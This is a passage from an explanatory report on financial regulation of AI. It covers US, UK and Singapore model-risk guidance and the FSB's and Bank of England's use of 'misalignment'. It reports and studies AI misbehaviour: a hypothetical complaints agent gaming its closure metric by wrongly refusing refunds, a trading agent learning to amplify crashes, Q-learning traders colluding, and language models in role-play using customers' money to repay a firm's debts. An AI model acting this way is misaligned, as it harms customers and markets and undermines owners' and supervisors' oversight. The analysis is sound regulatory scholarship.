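On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, replaced that guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) keeps the three checks but narrows much of the rest.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | "Complex" quantitative methods, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
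| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and methods warrant |
| Extreme inputs | Banks should test them to find where a model stops working | No specific recommendation |

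The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift toward a more flexible approach based on principles. The change also made the guidance weaker in practice. SR 11-7 was formally guidance too, but it told all banks to make their internal policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations". The agencies now state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that skips a validation should therefore not be criticised for that alone, but the agencies may act if the unvalidated model then causes large losses.

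### Generative and agentic AI

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the 2026 guidance, calling these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a neural network that estimates a borrower's chance of default but not to a language model that summarises the borrower's application.

Many banking systems will combine models that the guidance covers with AI agents that it doesn't. Suppose a neural network scores each payment for fraud, and an AI agent reads the score and decides whether to freeze the account. If the agent freezes an honest customer's account, the guidance applies to the score but not to the agent's decision. The agencies still expect banks to use their general risk management to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. Two opinion articles in American Banker disagree about how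 much this helps. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, while *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left such tools out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date.

In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have done so. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners had already begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reported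 in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order from that autumn, but the term covers the same systems as before. The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, because it can change the operational, compliance and credit risks that banks already manage. Banks could apply stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the system is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

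According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework treats some model risk principles as possibly "instructive" for generative and agentic systems, but creates no new expectations for banks. An examiner may therefore ask a bank about an AI agent when there is no agreed standard for the answers.

### Britain and Singapore

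The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, keeps such systems within its expectations for model risk. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. It identifies the same two sources of model risk, error and misuse. A supervisory statement sets expectations, not rules, but the PRA has not promised to withhold criticism as the US agencies have.

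The PRA also defines a model more broadly. Its definition includes qualitative outputs, which can be text, whereas the 2011 and 2026 US definitions both require a quantitative output. A language model that writes a credit assessment can therefore count as a model in the UK. The bank would then have to classify and validate it, and its validators would have to work out how to back-test written output.

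The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) chose to write guidelines about AI instead of extending rules about models, and began consulting on them on 13 November 2025. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists four subjects: oversight, risk management systems, controls over the life cycle of an AI system, and the staff and capacity a firm needs. MAS also named risks that a traditional model validator would rarely see. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) mentions leaks of customer data to outside AI tools and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a language model reads.

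MAS adopted the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The consultation had proposed a 12-month transition. In the final version, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, but firms have until October 2028 for life cycle controls and capabilities. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it judges how risky the firm is.

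Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two resources that firms can use, a toolkit with case studies that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) released in March 2026 and a handbook on guardrails for generative AI from the country's banking association.

### Extrapolation: intended purpose and tested range

The 2011 guidance addressed extrapolation by warning against using a model outside the environment the bank designed it for. This can happen deliberately, when the bank enters a new market, or unnoticed, as customers change. The guidance also recommended testing extreme inputs to find the range in which the model works, and watching for cases that approach or exceed that range.

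These controls catch different failures. Suppose a bank uses data on customers earning between $20,000 and $150,000 to build and test a model that predicts credit card defaults.

| Use of the model | Within its intended purpose? | Within its tested range? |
|---|---|---|
| A card for someone earning $60,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A card for someone earning $400,000 | Yes | No |
| A car loan for someone earning $60,000 | No | Yes |

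The $400,000 customer requires extrapolation in the research sense. The car loan is a distribution shift, because people may repay differently when the lender can take their car. A check that considered only purpose would stop the car loan but approve the $400,000 customer.

In 2026 the agencies kept the warning about purpose but dropped the specific advice on extreme inputs. They still mention "out-of-time" testing, which uses records from a different period. Such testing will reveal a model's limits only if the other period was unusual enough.

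A recession shows why the tested range matters. Suppose a bank has records from years when unemployment was between 4% and 8%, and a straight line fits them well:

default rate in % = 0.5 × unemployment rate in % − 1

Unemployment then reaches 12%. The line predicts that 5% of loans will default, but 9% do. The bank loses half of each defaulted loan, so on a $1 billion portfolio it loses $45 million instead of the $25 million it expected. Nobody misused the model, because predicting losses in bad years was part of its purpose.

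Banks often add a safety margin to their estimates. A margin of 50% would raise this estimate to $37.5 million, still $7.5 million short. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that even an extreme value from a badly estimated distribution may not be conservative. They also considered validation important in good times, when recent data show little sign of stress. EASA's aircraft-spacing tool would have switched to a different model at this point. Under the 2011 guidance, managers decided how to respond, and could limit the model's use, rely on it less or develop a new approach.

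### Bias: validators and lending law

Bank validators already look for statistical bias under other names. The 2026 guidance never uses the word "bias", but it tells banks to consider adjusting or rebuilding a model whose forecasts show "persistent deviations" from outcomes. The 2011 guidance mentioned preventing bias in validation, but there the word meant partiality among the validators.

Data bias is a harder problem for lenders than the guidance suggests. The 2011 text called for data that were "reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio or market conditions". But a bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. If it used to reject most applicants from one district, its records may represent its existing borrowers accurately and still include almost nobody from that district. The PRA goes a little further and expects banks to ensure that the data used to develop models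 contain no inappropriate bias.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main US law against discrimination in lending. It protects applicants on grounds including race, sex and age. The Act forbids direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment. Regulators long interpreted it as also forbidding disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group and the lender either has no legitimate need for the rule or could meet that need in a less harmful way.

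A validator and a discrimination lawyer can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the bank compares two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from group A | 700 | 680 |
| Approved from group B | 400 | 520 |
| Defaults among those approved | 33 of 1,100 (3.0%) | 37 of 1,200 (3.1%) |

A validator interested only in the default rate would slightly prefer Model 1. The lawyer would point out that Model 2 approves 120 more people from group B with almost no increase in defaults, so the bank has a less harmful way to meet its need. Neither has made a mistake, and conceptual soundness does not require the validator to search for Model 2.

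Federal agencies have largely given up the disparate impact test. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made enforcing it a low priority, and that July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation under the Act, began the process of removing the test from that regulation. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring in April 2026. That guidance was one of the few documents for examiners that covered safety and compliance issues together, in an appendix.

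Lenders still face other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also enforce their own rules. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations, including that its AI underwriting harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. A national lender therefore has good reason to keep comparing approval rates, even though its federal examiner may no longer ask for them.

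### Can a validated model have the wrong target?

The word "misalignment" appears once in the 2026 guidance, where it refers to the incentives of staff, such as model developers and validators. The agencies also want model development to be "aligned with the intended use". That sounds close to the research idea of alignment, but it doesn't cover what happens if the bank states the intended use badly.

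Suppose a bank wants to raise the credit limits of its most valuable customers. It trains a model to predict each customer's revenue over the next 12 months, and the predictions are exactly right.

| Type of customer | First-year revenue | Second-year result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | $300 | −$500 | −$200 |
| Steady | $120 | $110 | $230 |

The model ranks struggling customers first because they pay more interest and fees before they default. If the bank raises the limits of 10,000 of them, it earns $3 million in the first year but loses $2 million over two years. Raising the limits of 10,000 steady customers instead would earn it $2.3 million over two years. The model has no statistical bias, the bank uses it as planned, and a back-test after 12 months would show no problem. An alignment researcher would call this a badly specified objective, as with the health program that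 predicted cost instead of need.

A check of conceptual soundness should arguably catch this. The 2011 guidance called for a clear statement of purpose, scrutiny of key assumptions and a justification for any data used as a proxy. First-year revenue is a proxy for a customer's value, so a validator could ask why the bank expects the two to match, and could compare the model with one that predicts two years of results. Overrides might be another clue if experienced staff kept refusing to raise the limits of customers who were obviously in trouble. The 2026 guidance doesn't mention overrides, but it still calls for validators to assess key modelling choices, which surely include the choice of target.

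The case against is that the 2011 guidance has validators verify that a model performs "in line with" its design objectives and business uses. If the bank has written "predict first-year revenue" as the objective, the model meets it. The passage on stand-in data is about the information used to develop a model, and a validator could reasonably read it as covering only the inputs. Outcomes analysis won't help either, because it compares predicted revenue with actual revenue. The people best placed to object may not want to. The agencies observed in 2011 that users seldom challenge a result that benefits them, and this model probably benefits a manager with an annual bonus.

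The first argument is stronger when the bank has stated its purpose more broadly than its target. If the documented purpose is to "find customers who will be valuable over the life of the account", a validator has grounds to reject a 12-month target. If it is only to "maximise revenue this year", the validator can show that the model is accurate but has little basis for calling it wrong. A review of conceptual soundness can therefore reveal a gap between what a bank wanted and what it measured, if the bank wrote down what it wanted.

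It offers much less protection to customers. Suppose the struggling customers never default but pay high fees for ten years. The target now suits the bank, and only the customers are worse off. Under the 2026 definition, this creates no model risk unless it leads to adverse financial consequences for the bank, such as a fine. The wider 2011 definition included damage to a bank's reputation, but the Fed had already removed reputational risk from its bank examinations in June 2025, according to a note on its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7. Consumer protection law may still forbid the bank's conduct, but a model validator might never consider it.

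A wrong target is more dangerous when an AI agent pursues it, because the agent acts on it directly. Suppose a bank lets an agent answer complaints, refund up to $50 and close cases, and scores it on the share of cases it closes within a day. The agent learns that the quickest way to close a case is to tell customers they have no claim. This is specification gaming, and every step is within the agent's permissions. If the agent wrongly refuses 2,000 refunds of $40 in a year, customers lose $80,000. That is so little for a large bank that the bank may have classified the agent as low-risk.

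Under the OCC's November framework, a bank may document what an agent is not designed to do and monitor both its average performance and rare, serious failures. A monitor that tracked how quickly the agent closed claims would show excellent results. To find wrongly refused claims, the bank would have to check a sample of refusals to see whether those customers were owed money. The OCC's advice on human review allows this check but does not require it.

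## Financial stability authorities: misalignment as market harm

Financial stability authorities have extended the term misalignment to cover AI that harms markets, even when it does what its owner wants. Bank supervisors mostly ask whether a model could cause losses for the bank that uses it, while financial stability authorities ask whether many firms acting at once could turn a shock into a crisis. They can therefore object to a trading system even if it makes money for its owner and has passed every validation test.

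Two publications from 2024, neither of them binding, did much to bring the term "misalignment" into central banking. In May, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), gave his own views in a speech about trading algorithms. The FPC looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole. In November, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a definition of the term.

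### Hall's two trading algorithms

In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) drew directly on AI safety research. He distinguished model failure, in which a model does not do what people asked, from model misspecification, in which they asked for the wrong thing. He illustrated misspecification with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the world's resources to do it. He also mentioned the boat-racing game in a footnote on specification gaming.

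Hall then imagined two trading algorithms. The first, "Val", estimates what an asset is really worth and trades whenever the price differs. Hall's main worry about Val was that investors would move their money to similar systems until most of the market held the same positions. He compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. The fund's risk calculations left out earlier periods of high volatility, such as 1987, so its near-collapse was partly a failure of extrapolation.

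The second algorithm, "Flo", analyses other traders' behaviour to profit from what they are about to do. It might learn that it makes the most money when markets are unstable, and so learn to make shocks worse. This could happen without any mistake in training. In an invented example, Flo earns $10,000 on a calm day and $1 million on a turbulent one, and 1 day in 100 is turbulent, so its average profit is $19,900 a day. Selling heavily whenever prices dip costs it $5,000 a day but raises the chance of turbulence to 3%, which increases its average profit to $34,700 a day. Training that rewards profit will therefore favour the heavy selling.

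Although the owner got the profit they wanted, Hall described this as a risk that the incentives of trading agents become "misaligned with that of regulators and the public good". Alignment researchers usually compare a system's goal with the intentions of its designers or users, whereas Hall compared it with the interests of people who neither built the system nor use it. He justified this by treating traders' profit as a proxy for fair prices and a working market. Society lets traders pursue profit because their trades usually produce both, but an algorithm that pursues profit hard enough may break that connection.

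### The Financial Stability Board's definition

The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines misaligned systems as ones that fail to work as intended or to meet "legal and regulatory standards". Its executive summary gives a slightly wider definition, covering systems "not calibrated to operate within legal, regulatory, and ethical boundaries". The board cites two research papers for the general idea of alignment, but the narrow research definition does not include law or regulation.

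The FSB's main example is a system that bets that a bank's shares will fall, then spreads false information about the bank to start a run on it. The example came from Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC. The FSB explains that it is hard to write down every legal and ethical requirement in advance, so a system may maximise profit in ways its designers forgot to rule out. This describes a badly specified objective well but leaves out goal misgeneralisation.

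The "or" in the definition makes it very broad, as some hypothetical cases show:

| What the trading system does | Does its owner want this? | Misaligned under the FSB's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads a rumour that its owner would have forbidden | No | Yes |
| Manipulates a price on its owner's instructions | Yes | Yes, because this breaks the law |
| Buys the wrong shares because of a data error | No | Yes, because it does not work as intended |
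| Learns to avoid competing with rival systems, without any agreement | Probably | Unclear |
| Sells in a crash at the same moment as every other system | Yes | No |

Only the rumour would count as misalignment under Paul Christiano's narrower definition, if the owner's intentions are what matter. The data error is an ordinary mistake. In the manipulation case, the owner is at fault because the system does what the owner intends.

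The FSB presents collusion between rival systems as a current example of misalignment. But if a system's owner is happy with the profits and no law forbids the conduct, the system meets both parts of the definition of alignment. Such collusion would clearly count as misalignment only under the executive summary's reference to ethical boundaries. Systems that all sell at once in a crash may do the most damage, but the FSB deals with that separately, under market correlations.

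Misalignment is a minor category in the FSB's report. The FSB singled out four vulnerabilities for their potential to increase systemic risk: dependence on a few suppliers, market correlations, cyber attacks, and model risk together with data quality and governance. It put misalignment under "other vulnerabilities", with fraud and disinformation. It suggested that authorities gather better data, check whether existing rules are adequate and improve their ability to supervise AI, but none of these suggestions is specific to misalignment.

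### The same idea without the word

In April 2025, the FPC took up Hall's concern about Flo. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the committee warned that autonomous trading models might "learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. It also warned that models could collude or manipulate markets without their human managers intending or knowing it. The report does not use the word "misalignment".

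The committee wrote instead that advanced models could "rationally" exploit opportunities for profit in a destabilising way. This wording is arguably clearer because it does not suggest a malfunction. An engineer who reads that a system is misaligned will look for a fault, but Flo has none from its owner's point of view.

The Bank of England also described extrapolation in ordinary language. It warned that neural networks may behave unexpectedly in market conditions unlike those in their training data, and noted that good data are scarce in many markets. The warning was mostly about the future, since in a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous.

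### Whose goals count

This change of meaning reflects an old problem in economics. A firm that sells in a falling market avoids a loss but pushes some of the cost onto everyone else. The Bank of England notes that firms may lack the information or the incentive to consider how their actions affect the whole system. An AI system that accurately follows such a firm's goals will also leave those costs out of its decisions.

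One could object that this makes the word useless. Human traders also profit from instability, as Hall acknowledged, and nobody calls them misaligned. If every profitable action that harms someone else counts as misalignment, the term covers much of what economists already call market failure, which research on training AI systems will do little to fix.

A reasonable answer to this objection is that AI may find harmful strategies that nobody chose. A human trader who plans to start a panic knows what she is doing and can expect a penalty, whereas Flo's manager might see only a rising profit and not know where it came from. The objection still matters for deciding who should act. Better testing inside the firm may be enough if the manager would stop Flo after learning how it made the profit. But if the manager would rather keep the profit, someone outside the firm has to forbid the strategy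 or make it unprofitable.

### Traders that learn to hold back

The best evidence that profit-seeking algorithms can harm a market in this way comes from a simulation. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading algorithms would learn to collude if each was rewarded only for its own profit. The algorithms could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

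In the basic version, two algorithms know the true value of an asset and trade it against people who do not. Some of these people buy and sell at random, while others ignore the news and buy more when the price is low and less when it is high. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from the algorithms and the random traders, but not who placed which. Each period, a new asset replaces the old one.

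The temptation to collude comes from the way large orders move the price. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than usual, and every 1,000 units the two algorithms buy between them raise its price by $1. This simplified calculation leaves out the random traders and keeps the market maker's response fixed:

| First algorithm buys | Second algorithm buys | Price rise | First algorithm's profit | Second algorithm's profit |
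|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

If both compete, each buys 4,000 units. Each would earn more if both bought only 3,000, as they would in a cartel. But either one could earn even more by buying 4,500 while the other stays at 3,000, so a cartel usually needs some way to punish cheating. The cartel also makes the price less accurate, because the price rises by only $6 of the $12 it should, compared with $8 under competition.

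Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with a score for every trade it could make in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The 0.95 makes future profits count for slightly less than present ones. A situation consists of the previous price, the asset's previous value and its current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 sizes of trade, each algorithm has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 scores to learn. At first it mostly trades at random, but over time it increasingly picks the trade with the highest score.

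Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions. A session counted as settled once neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. Across a wide range of settings, the algorithms settled on trading less than competitors would, and so earned higher profits. Hall, citing an earlier version of the study, said the algorithms' profits in some environments were almost as high as a full cartel's.

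The algorithms colluded in two ways, depending on how much the price revealed. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, an algorithm could tell from the last price whether its rival had held back. If the price had moved only moderately, both continued to trade cautiously. After a large move, both traded aggressively for a while, which punished cheating. In the example above, a cheater gains $2,250 once but loses $2,000, compared with the cartel, in each period of renewed competition. Two such periods are enough to make cheating unprofitable, even after discounting.

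When random trading was heavy, the price revealed too little for this to work, and the algorithms traded cautiously because of an error in learning. Suppose an aggressive trade is worth $20 and a cautious one $18. A run of bad luck may lower the aggressive trade's score to $15. The algorithm then stops making that trade, so the score stays too low. If good luck raises the score to $25 instead, the algorithm keeps making the trade and soon corrects the mistake. Bad luck affects aggressive trades more because they are larger, so both algorithms end up too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

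They also call it a bias, and it is close to statistical bias, since the algorithms consistently undervalue aggressive trades. An estimation error can therefore cause a harm that the FSB lists under misalignment. The owner of a biased model normally has good reason to correct it, but if both owners corrected this error, their algorithms would compete and both would earn less.

In both cases, more collusion left prices further from true values and made the market less liquid, meaning that trades moved the price more. More competitors weaken both kinds of collusion, but reducing random trading weakens the kind that comes from the learning error and strengthens the kind that relies on punishment.

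### Is it really collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejected the study's main term, "collusion". He pointed out that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the researchers rule out any agreement, communication or intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning, but Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results. They accept that the learning error might not count as collusion under a definition used in earlier research on pricing algorithms.

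The dispute matters more for the law than for the market, because the price is equally inaccurate whatever the cause is called. US competition authorities look for communication or evidence of shared intent, so Dou and colleagues conclude that existing enforcement largely misses this kind of conduct. Under Brown's definition, the conduct would remain lawful. To stop it, an authority would have to argue from the harm to the market, which the wider meaning of misalignment allows.

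A more practical doubt is how long the training took. The sessions needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at one trade a second without a break is between about eight months and 1,600 years. No firm would let an algorithm learn in a live market for that long. The researchers reply that firms already train such systems in simulated markets before using them. That is a fair answer for an algorithm that trains against copies of itself, but the experiment does not establish that algorithms trained separately by rival firms would cooperate when they first traded in the same market.

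The basic experiment also had only two informed traders and a fairly simple learning method, though the results held when the researchers varied the learning speed and when the market maker used Q-learning too. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Some newer work studies language models instead. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, examines coordination failures among them and ways to stabilise their behaviour.

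### A language model in charge of customers' money

Researchers at the Bank of Italy studied a more familiar form of misalignment by testing whether language models would break rules that protect customers. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues told twelve models to act as the chief executive of a financial firm and gave them the chance to use customers' assets to repay the firm's debts. The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The researchers wrote in a personal capacity, although the Bank of Italy later published the study in its own series.

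The researchers started from a basic scenario and then changed one feature at a time, such as the executive's attitude to risk, the expected profit or the strictness of regulation. They measured the effect of each change with logistic regression, which estimates how a factor alters the odds of an outcome. The same change in odds can lower the rate of misuse by different amounts, depending on the model's starting rate. For example, if stricter regulation cuts the odds of misuse to a third of their previous level, the rate for a model that misuses the money in 50% of runs will fall to 25%, while the rate for a model that starts at 90% will fall only to 75%.

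The twelve models differed widely in how often they misused the money in the basic scenario. Most changes to the scenario had the effects an economist would expect. Risk aversion, profit expectations and regulation all affected the models' choices, though by different amounts. Internal governance was an exception. Central Banking's *‘Chat Bankman-Fried’ has poor grasp of governance* reported that the models understood what embezzlement implies but took more risks when governance structures were in place. A bank that relied on telling a model about its oversight arrangements might therefore make the model behave worse.

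This experiment is easier to interpret than the trading simulation because taking customers' money counts as misaligned under almost any definition of alignment that includes the law, and nobody has to decide how much competition a market should have. It still leaves open whose goals count, because a model that takes the money may be trying to save the firm it works for.

The main weakness is the role-play. A model that plays an executive in a situation like FTX's may be continuing a well-known story, and its answers may not predict what it would do with real accounts. Biancotti and colleagues acknowledge that such simulations have limits and that broader tests cost more. The models also date from 2024, so the differences between them are weak evidence about current products. The method is still useful because a bank could run the same test on any model before giving it access to payments.

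### Simulations of herding

The Bank of England has concentrated on herding, in which many systems buy or sell together. In October 2025, members of its AI Consortium, who come from industry, universities and public bodies, discussed how AI could spread a shock through the financial system. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record their concern that AI agents could speed up the spread of "flawed updates or misaligned actions" between connected systems. The minutes do not define "misaligned actions", and members' views are not Bank policy.

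Herding can occur without misalignment in the research sense. Suppose ten funds use AI agents, and each agent must sell $100 million of the same bond once its price has fallen by a set amount. Each sale deepens the fall by 0.5 percentage points. If all ten agents sell after a 2% fall, the fall grows to 7%. If their limits are spread evenly from 2% to 11%, only the first agent sells, and the fall stops at 2.5%. The agents follow their owners' instructions in both cases, which differ only in how similar those instructions are.

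In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was working with other countries' authorities on simulations of such behaviour. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, added that the work could explore "how agents' objective functions should best take account of public policy objectives". She did not use the word misalignment, but this is probably the most direct statement so far of the idea in Hall's speech. A trading agent's score would include the market's interests as well as its owner's.

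Such a score could subtract a penalty for the agent's effect on prices:

score = profit − penalty × effect on price

A large enough penalty would make an agent sell more slowly in a crash. But its owner would get worse prices than rivals whose agents had no penalty, so few firms would adopt one voluntarily. Someone would also have to set the size of the penalty. If it is too large, agents may refuse to trade at all, and a market with no buyers is also unstable.

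The simulations are now part of Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare language models acting as portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules, and study what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, it will also study ways to influence the agents' behaviour. The project was still under way in June 2026, and the partners do not appear to have published results since.

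The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, gives some reason to think regulators still have time to act. Trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, and seldom let it trade by itself. Bank staff were also studying trading and payments by AI agents in more depth. Bruce (2026) reported in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that the Treasury Committee had earlier accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed. It has so far produced research and monitoring, but no new rule about what goals a trading agent may pursue.

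### Controls in force and under study

British authorities already have several controls that apply to trading systems, though they designed none of them for misalignment:

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Rules against market abuse | In force |
| Named senior managers who are personally accountable | In force |
| Monitoring through surveys, market data and supervision | In use |
| Training agents to follow the regulatory rule book | Suggested by Hall |
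| Stress tests that look for hidden incentives to amplify shocks | Suggested by Hall |
| Simulations of herding by language models | Under way |
| Public policy goals in an agent's score | Possible subject of research |

Holding managers accountable is a good way to control failures that a firm can see. Hall argued that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one must answer for the difference, which should discourage careless use. Accountability is less effective against collusion, because a manager can inspect her own algorithm but not her rivals' orders, and a single algorithm that trades cautiously looks respectable. A regulator with data from several firms is more likely to notice that they are all trading cautiously together.

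Regulators can enforce market-abuse rules against a system like Flo if investigators can identify what it did. Flo's strategy raised its average profit by $14,800 a day, so fines must average more than that per day to make the strategy unprofitable. If investigators caught it on only 1 day in 100, each fine would have to exceed $1.48 million.

If those fines were added to Flo's training score, Flo could raise its score either by obeying the rules or by becoming harder to catch. Hall saw this risk and wanted tests of whether an agent values compliance itself. He suggested adapting a method from the AI company Anthropic, in which a model learns to judge its own output against a written "constitution", with the regulatory rule book as the constitution. He also wanted firms to repeat the training so that models did not forget the rules, and to keep a kill switch. However, the FSB warns that many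 firms switching off their systems at once could deepen the stress in a crisis.

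## How far each term keeps its research meaning

Regulators in all four sectors use the word bias but seldom mean the same thing by it. Few use the word extrapolation, although most guard against the problem under another name. Only two official reports, one from the US Department of Energy and one from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), name misalignment as a category of AI risk.

In the table, "replaced" means a body covers at least part of the idea with another term, usually an older one from its own field. "Widened" means the body keeps the word but adds something the narrow research definition leaves out.

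| Body | Misalignment | Bias | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | Kept, though some ordinary mistakes also fit | Merged with misalignment and distribution shift | Kept |
| Ofgem | Replaced by "maloperation" | Narrowed to unfair bias, with other senses appearing unannounced | Absent |
| EASA, 2024 guidance | Excluded by scope | Split into data bias and model bias, with fairness separate | Replaced by the operational design domain |
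| FDA, on medical devices | Replaced in part by rules on the reference standard | Merged: statistical bias and unequal accuracy share a definition | Replaced by "intended use" |
| Health bodies, on generative AI | Replaced by "hallucination" and "scope creep" | Kept as a listed risk | Replaced by "intended purpose" |
| US bank supervisors, 2026 guidance | Absent in the AI sense | Replaced by "persistent deviations", with unfair bias left to lending law | Replaced by warnings about use beyond the intended purpose |
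| Financial stability authorities | Widened by the FSB to include the law | No category of its own | Replaced by plain description at the Bank of England |

Some of these cells are judgement calls. For example, a stricter reader could mark the Energy Department's use of "misalignment" as merged, because it also covers ordinary mistakes.

### Misalignment

Goal misgeneralisation is the part of the research meaning of misalignment that regulators most often leave out. The FSB attributes misalignment to the difficulty of writing down every requirement, which is a problem with the stated objective. The Energy Department mentions training data as a cause but doesn't distinguish between learning a wrong goal and learning a wrong fact. Regulators probably leave out goal misgeneralisation because they can ask to see a written objective, but can infer a learned goal only from what a system does when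 conditions change.

The FSB added legal limits to the meaning of "misalignment", and Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England added the health of the market. The Energy Department listed energy use alongside misalignment but did not change the word's meaning. The FSB's version is less unusual than it may look to an alignment researcher. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, points out that "alignment" can already refer to two very different targets, one particular user or the values of society.

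A large US bank could meet two meanings of "misalignment". The 2026 guidance on model risk uses the word to describe the incentives of staff, while the FSB's report uses it to describe an AI system that breaks the law or does not work as intended. If its board asked for a paper on misalignment, the risk department might write about bonuses for model developers and the trading desk about algorithms that spread rumours.

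Both reports that made misalignment a category are advisory. The bodies that approve products or supervise firms mostly preferred terms such as "intended purpose". These terms are more practical because an inspector can compare what a note-taking tool did with what its maker said it was for, but would struggle to prove what goal the tool had. Two reports are too few to establish a rule, though.

### Bias

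The meaning of "bias" shifted towards unfairness even in engineering documents. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review on AI in engineered systems, defines algorithmic bias as systematic errors or prejudices that lead to "unfair or discriminatory outcomes". Under this definition, a wind forecast that is always too high would not count as biased unless it led to an unfair outcome for someone.

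The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. A demand forecast that is 10% too high for every town is unbiased by that definition, because it treats all the towns alike. The definition in the FDA's glossary also leaves out this kind of uniform error, so its wording may well derive from the standard.

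Of these regulators, EASA keeps "bias" closest to its statistical meaning. In an annex to its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA expects developers to account for the trade-off between bias and variance when they choose a family of models, as part of the evidence that their training process is reproducible. The glossary also uses "bias" to mean one of the numbers that a neural network learns. Engineers can probably tell these uses apart from context.

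Regulators almost entirely dropped Geman and colleagues' idea that a model needs some bias to learn. Policy documents generally treat bias as something to find and reduce. EASA comes closest to keeping the idea when it refers to a trade-off, in which a developer may accept a little more bias in return for a more stable model.

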